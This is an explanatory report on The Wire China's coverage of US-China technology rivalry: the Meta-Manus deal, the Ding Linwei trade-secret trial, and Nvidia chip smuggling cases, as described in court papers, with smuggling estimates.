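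Chen and his colleagues underestimated what Beijing could do about Meta's acquisition of Manus. They wrote in January that it had little option but to examine what Manus had done before leaving China, but China's economic planning regulator later stopped the acquisition itself. According to *Beijing Unwinds the Meta-Manus Deal*, a podcast episode by the research firm Trivium China, regulators ordered the companies to unwind the deal, using dormant powers to review foreign investment.

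Washington's victory therefore lasted about four months, but Beijing did not clearly win either. Manus had said in December that it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and Silicon Valley, and cancelling the sale does not bring them back to China. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, had warned in the January article that punishing companies that expand abroad would hurt China's own start-ups. If other founders decide to leave earlier, or never to set up a Chinese company at all, Beijing will have stopped Meta from buying one company but lost others. It is too early to know whether founders will do this.

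### The trial of Ding Linwei

Unlike the Manus founders, who left China openly, Ding Linwei, a Google software engineer in California, was secretly preparing to move there. Chen travelled to San Francisco for his trial in January 2026 and described it in *The Moonlighter* for The Wire China.

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts also required them to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. They said he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages from his work laptop to a personal account, and that 2,425 of those pages contained 105 trade secrets. The files described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Ding had pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into a notes app, turned the notes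 into PDFs and uploaded those. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed the identifying details that Google's monitoring software scanned for.

The uploads began in May 2022. That month, Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that soon offered him the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, without telling Google. Prosecutors said he created an email account in the name of a Google vice president to give himself a reference for MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, and then downloaded a voice changer the day before the incubator was due to call. While Ding was in China, an intern scanned his badge at the office. In November he told investors in Beijing he would "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

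Ding's lawyers argued that the files were personal notes to help him remember his work, and that being a bad employee is not a crime. Their expert witness found it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents. Chen also reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. But he downloaded the secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. That makes the claim that they were personal notes harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that he used them.

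Chen's article ends with the jury taking less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. In June Judge Vince Chhabria refused to order a new trial, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He put off the question of whether Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August he threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit that government, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. In the ruling, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

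The dates in Chen's account help explain the ruling. The Justice Department says the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding met a state-owned company in Shanghai and officials in Chongqing in November 2023, and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai around December. These contacts show that by the end of 2023 he wanted state support for his company, but they are weaker evidence of his intent when he copied the files.

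On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts his fine at $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

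In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities in the MiraclePlus group. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the government accused them of taking part in or supporting the theft, and that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The accusation against MiraclePlus is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' statement at trial that Ding had deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google.

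The case is poor evidence that stolen secrets are helping China catch up. Zhisuan had only two full-time employees and one part-timer. A Chinese venture capital firm had earlier turned down Ding and his partner because their plan lacked technical detail, and one company had told Ding's recruiter that people used to Google's in-house systems might not adapt well elsewhere.

### Frontier models

Chen wrote much less about the models that made Chinese AI famous, and none of the articles confirmed as his is mainly about a frontier model or the company behind it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that a Wire China guide to the industry, not confirmed as Chen's, described as equal to its Western peers, far cheaper to produce and trained on much weaker chips. His colleagues wrote more about these subjects. *Scoring the AI Race, a Year after the DeepSeek Shock*, Rachel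 Cheung's March 2026 scorecard for The Wire China, compares the two countries on energy, data centres, chips and applications as well as models. Personal Learnings credits Berman with an article on six Chinese AI and chip companies that had raised $3.6 billion on the Hong Kong stock market in the first weeks of 2026.

According to The Wire China's scorecard, Chinese companies brought out a series of competitive models in the year after DeepSeek's release and proved that they could keep up with OpenAI, Google and other American leaders. But as AI moves into workplaces, homes and phones, the magazine adds, companies are competing on more than how smart their models are. A chip shortage may hurt Chinese companies more in this broader competition, because they need compute for every customer they serve.

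Chinese models can be competitive despite Chen's failing grade for chips, because Chinese laboratories can train them on American chips that they bought before a ban, rent abroad or obtain illegally.

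## How restricted chips reached China, 2024 to 2026

### A TSMC chip in a Huawei processor

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian chip analysis firm, examined a Huawei card for training AI models and, according to Asia Times, found an Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI processor. TSMC had made a chip inside that processor, although the foreign direct product rule had barred it from supplying Huawei since 2020. At the end of the month, The Wire China (2024) published *TSMC's Huawei Headache*, in which Chen and Noah Berman looked into how Huawei had got the chip. TSMC supplies only about 500 companies, so there were few possible intermediaries, and the reporters traced one through ownership records.

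The suspect was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Two people told Reuters (2024) that Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the Huawei processor, and that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo. The match is the strongest evidence in the case, because TSMC manufactures to its customers' designs and two companies are unlikely to produce the same design by accident. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei and had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it. According to PhoneArena, Huawei said TSMC had made no chips for it since the 2020 rules took effect.

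Ownership records are less useful for explaining how the chip got from Sophgo to Huawei. Sophgo grew out of the AI unit of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines (Sun, 2024). TrendForce cites records showing that a Bitmain co-founder still holds more than 20 percent of Sophgo through several layers of companies. This explains why TSMC might have taken Sophgo for an ordinary customer, but it doesn't connect Sophgo to Huawei. Reuters could not determine how Huawei got the chip.

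Without waiting for an answer, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt shipments of advanced AI chips to China, according to *Further Chip Restrictions on China*. TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and others that it would stop making their most advanced designs on 13 November. Much of the Chinese industry therefore lost its best manufacturer because of one suspected front company. The case also makes Huawei's progress harder to judge, since some of the processors it sold as Chinese may have contained chips from Taiwan.

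### The bill to locate chips

Nvidia can legally sell its chips almost anywhere outside China, but it has to trust that they stay there. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*, which Chen wrote in May 2025, opens with Jensen Huang telling reporters that there was "no evidence" of his chips being smuggled to China. It then turns to a bill that would test his claim. The Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties introduced that month, would require chipmakers to build location verification into their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

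Supporters favour a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was in the region and not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres to the north.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said the technology already exists, according to Air Freight News. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, disputes the charge that this amounts to spyware. It says the software would reveal only a chip's approximate region and nothing about the models or data on it. It also says chip operators already collect more than that, including each GPU's power use and temperature.

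Nvidia strongly opposes the bill. In an April 2026 episode of The Wire China's podcast, Chen said this was partly because China "absolutely detests" the idea of American suppliers sending it chips that report where they are. That is a serious commercial objection, since a Chinese customer who expects to be tracked has one more reason to buy from Huawei. The tracking is also technically limited. A fast reply can prove that a chip is near the server, but a slow or missing reply proves very little, and a smuggler can keep the chip off the internet. The government would know which chips had stopped responding, which is more than it knows now, but it would still have to investigate in person.

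By the time of that episode, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had sent the bill to the full House, and Senator Tom Cotton had asked the commerce secretary to put parts of it into effect without waiting for a vote. Chen attributed the sudden activity to the smuggling cases that prosecutors had been announcing since August 2025, two of which he investigated.

### The Texas case

On 8 December 2025, the day Trump said he would allow H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a ring that smuggled H100s and H200s. Chen told the story in *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*. Alan Hao Hsu, a 43-year-old Texas businessman, has pleaded guilty. He admitted agreeing to buy more than 7,000 GPUs from Lenovo for about $160 million through Hao Global, a shell company in Houston. Two Chinese companies paid Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan.

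The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 baseboards, costing $10.8 million in total. With eight GPUs per board, that came to 480 chips at $22,500 each. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States. A courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. In January 2025 Hsu paid the deposit on 300 more baseboards, costing $55.6 million, this time naming an AI company in Thailand as the user. When he tried to export the first of these through Atlanta in February, BIS agents seized them.

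After that, investigators allege, the ring moved its work to warehouses around New York City. Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer who ran a small IT business, directed workers there through a Chinese-language group chat. They covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels reading "SANDKYAN", a meaningless brand name. The ring then declared the goods as "adapters" and exported them to Canada. Investigators counted five such shipments.

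In May 2025 somebody told BIS about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent visited, and agents then quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought a thief had taken them. One of their associates offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom if a team could inspect the chips first. Prosecutors say Benlin Yuan, who helped run the American arm of the Beijing data-centre company Asiacom, organised the team. On 27 May its members opened the boxes in a BIS warehouse and compared the chips with photographs of the original labels, while agents watched on surveillance cameras. The ransom went to a government-controlled bank account. The next day the smugglers came with three trucks for the chips, and the agents detained the shipment.

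All of this comes from the court papers, which at first named neither the Chinese buyer nor Lenovo. Chen explained how he identified the buyer in the February episode of The Wire China's podcast. Prosecutors had left the Chinese title of a group chat in the indictment, and the title contained part of a company's name, Fuyun. In the same chat, an Asiacom employee called Fuyun a "best friend". Asiacom's parent company is publicly listed, so Chen searched its accounts and found a supplier with a matching name, the Shenzhen logistics company now called Shengda. A Chinese financial news article then led him to Fortune Global in Hong Kong. Finally, he found the web registration and the supplier's filings, which tie Fortune Global to Shengda.

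Chen took both names to the US Attorney's office, which declined to comment, but the government named the companies in a court filing the following week. The filing strongly supports his identification of the companies, the most important part of his work, but it does not establish whether Shengda controls Fortune Global or who wanted the chips. A logistics company has no obvious use for 2,400 of them. Asiacom's clients include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, but Chen reports nothing that links any of the four to the order.

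Lenovo told Chen that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court papers suggests that it knew. But the order's stated user was in Thailand, so "domestic" is a questionable description. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Chen that the question was whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. Lenovo may have had little reason to notice, because the whole $160 million would have been less than 1 percent of the $17.7 billion that its infrastructure business took in during 2025.

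Nvidia's spokesperson said the company sells mainly to well-known partners and does not support or repair restricted products. The spokesperson called building data centres out of smuggled parts "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", and also said China had enough domestic chips for all its military uses, "with millions to spare". That last claim is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's estimate of about 200,000 advanced Chinese chips in 2025, unless Nvidia was counting much weaker ones.

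When Chen's article appeared, Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston. Hsu pleaded guilty, but the accounts of the relabelling and the ransom are still allegations against Gong and Yuan.

### Super Micro

Until the spring of 2026, the people in these cases were mostly small traders who saw a chance to make money. *Inside Job*, Chen's April cover story for The Wire China, is about Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, one of Nvidia's oldest partners. Prosecutors accuse Liaw of selling restricted servers to China with the help of two other men. Super Micro, founded in 1993, builds servers in San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters, and spends about 65 percent of its purchasing budget with a single supplier, which analysts believe is Nvidia.

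According to prosecutors cited in eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, the defendants told executives at a front company in Southeast Asia what to order. Super Micro shipped the servers to its own facilities in Taiwan and then to the front company. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

The front company then needed something to show inspectors. Chen said on the podcast that the defendants allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen the labels and serial numbers on the real equipment, stuck them onto dummy servers, and let the auditors inspect those. A security camera recorded it. This is probably the best argument for the Chip Security Act, because a dummy server with a genuine label still has no working chip to respond to a signal.

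In late 2024, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious of how much the front company was buying and froze its shipments pending an audit. Prosecutors say Liaw pressed them to hurry and worked to get the freeze lifted. Asked whether the case shows that export controls can't work, Chen answered "yes and no". He thinks that "the flow of commerce just wants to happen anyway" and that officials who try to stop it face a Sisyphean task. But he pointed out that the company's checks had worked until a senior executive allegedly overrode them.

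The front company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The magazine's summary puts this at one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned in those years, while Chen gives a more exact figure of 7 percent, or one dollar in 14, on the podcast. Both figures cover sales to the front company, whether or not the servers reached China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, all from a few weeks in April and May 2025, although it says that most of what the company ordered went there.

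Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) later went further than the indictment, citing people familiar with the matter who say the front company is a Bangkok firm with a central role in Thailand's national AI programme and Alibaba was one of several final customers. If they are right, this case has a link to a leading Chinese AI company, which the Texas case lacks.

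Super Micro says it is cooperating with the authorities and that the alleged conduct broke its own rules, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. It has put Liaw and another defendant on leave. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", admitted four felonies on 8 October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial from November to March 2027.

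On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles over servers worth more than $300 million, nearly twice the value of the Texas orders (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). Fines are a poor measure of how well the government is curbing this trade. Fortune (2026) counts nearly $420 million in BIS penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for technology sent illegally to China, but $347 million of that came from Applied Materials and Cadence, which sell chipmaking machines and design software.

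### How much gets through

Lennart Heim told Chen that schemes like the one in Texas were unlikely to supply the clusters of a hundred thousand or a million GPUs that frontier models need. He thought the chips might go to research institutes or military users, who run simulations on smaller systems. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

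Both can be right, because two cases much larger than Hsu's make up nearly 90 percent of the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have alleged. Hsu agreed to buy 7,000 chips, but Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that, according to his plea deal, reached China. It would take about 370 schemes of that size to produce the median.

| Alleged case | H100-equivalents | Share of the listed total |
|---|---|---|
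| Super Micro | about 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | about 111,000 | 39% |
| Hao Global (the Texas case) | 1,776 | 0.6% |
| All others | about 28,000 | 10% |

Heim was also talking about clusters, not the national total. Reporters found dozens of sellers in China, many of whom handled only dozens of chips a month. Chips scattered among that many buyers can't train one large model together, however many there are, though they can run finished models or do smaller research jobs. But if most of the Super Micro servers reached a handful of large companies, as Bloomberg's sources suggest, that one scheme could have supplied enough chips for a cluster of the size Heim had in mind. He made his remark before the case became public.

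The estimate is rough. Epoch AI combined the results of two methods. The first starts from the alleged cases, discounts them for errors and for chips that never arrived, and then scales up to account for undetected smuggling. For example, if 150,000 H100-equivalents had got through in the known cases, and those cases were a quarter of the total, the total would be 600,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each is likely to sell.

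Epoch AI considers a detection rate of 25 percent most likely, but it based that figure partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. The Megaspeed entry is also uncertain. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled, but they could be somewhere else, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

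Two earlier estimates, from the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are fairly close to Epoch AI's. This agreement provides less support than it might seem, because ChinaTalk based its figure on CNAS's, and Epoch AI took much of its seller model from the same CNAS study, which Grunewald co-wrote. The low end of Epoch AI's range deserves more confidence than the median because it is close to the total from known cases. Even the low end would add about a quarter to what China makes or buys legally.

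Epoch AI thinks Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell to China, made up about half of what smugglers brought into the country in 2025. In his article on the Texas case, Chen cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwells. The report relies on one unnamed Trump administration official, so it is weak evidence about DeepSeek, but by then Blackwells do seem to have been available in China to companies willing to pay. Brokers could charge one and a half to two times the original price, and selling the chips is legal inside China.

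### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

Huang denied the trade until 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that, "regretfully", he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips inside, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the testimony as his first public acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China.

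Huang's account of Megaspeed makes his earlier denial look worse. He testified that he first learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. So he knew of the investigation when he told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence", and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list the next month. The investigation did not prove diversion, and he may have believed what he said. But in her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying repeatedly to the public and to investors to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

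Huang argued in Nvidia's defence that it can't control what happens to its chips further down the supply chain, and that it was learning about some of Megaspeed's affiliates from the press. That is plausible for a company that sells through server makers such as Lenovo and Super Micro. But he also told the senators that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia needed its customer's permission to locate its own chips, and it was still opposing the bill that would have given it another way to check.
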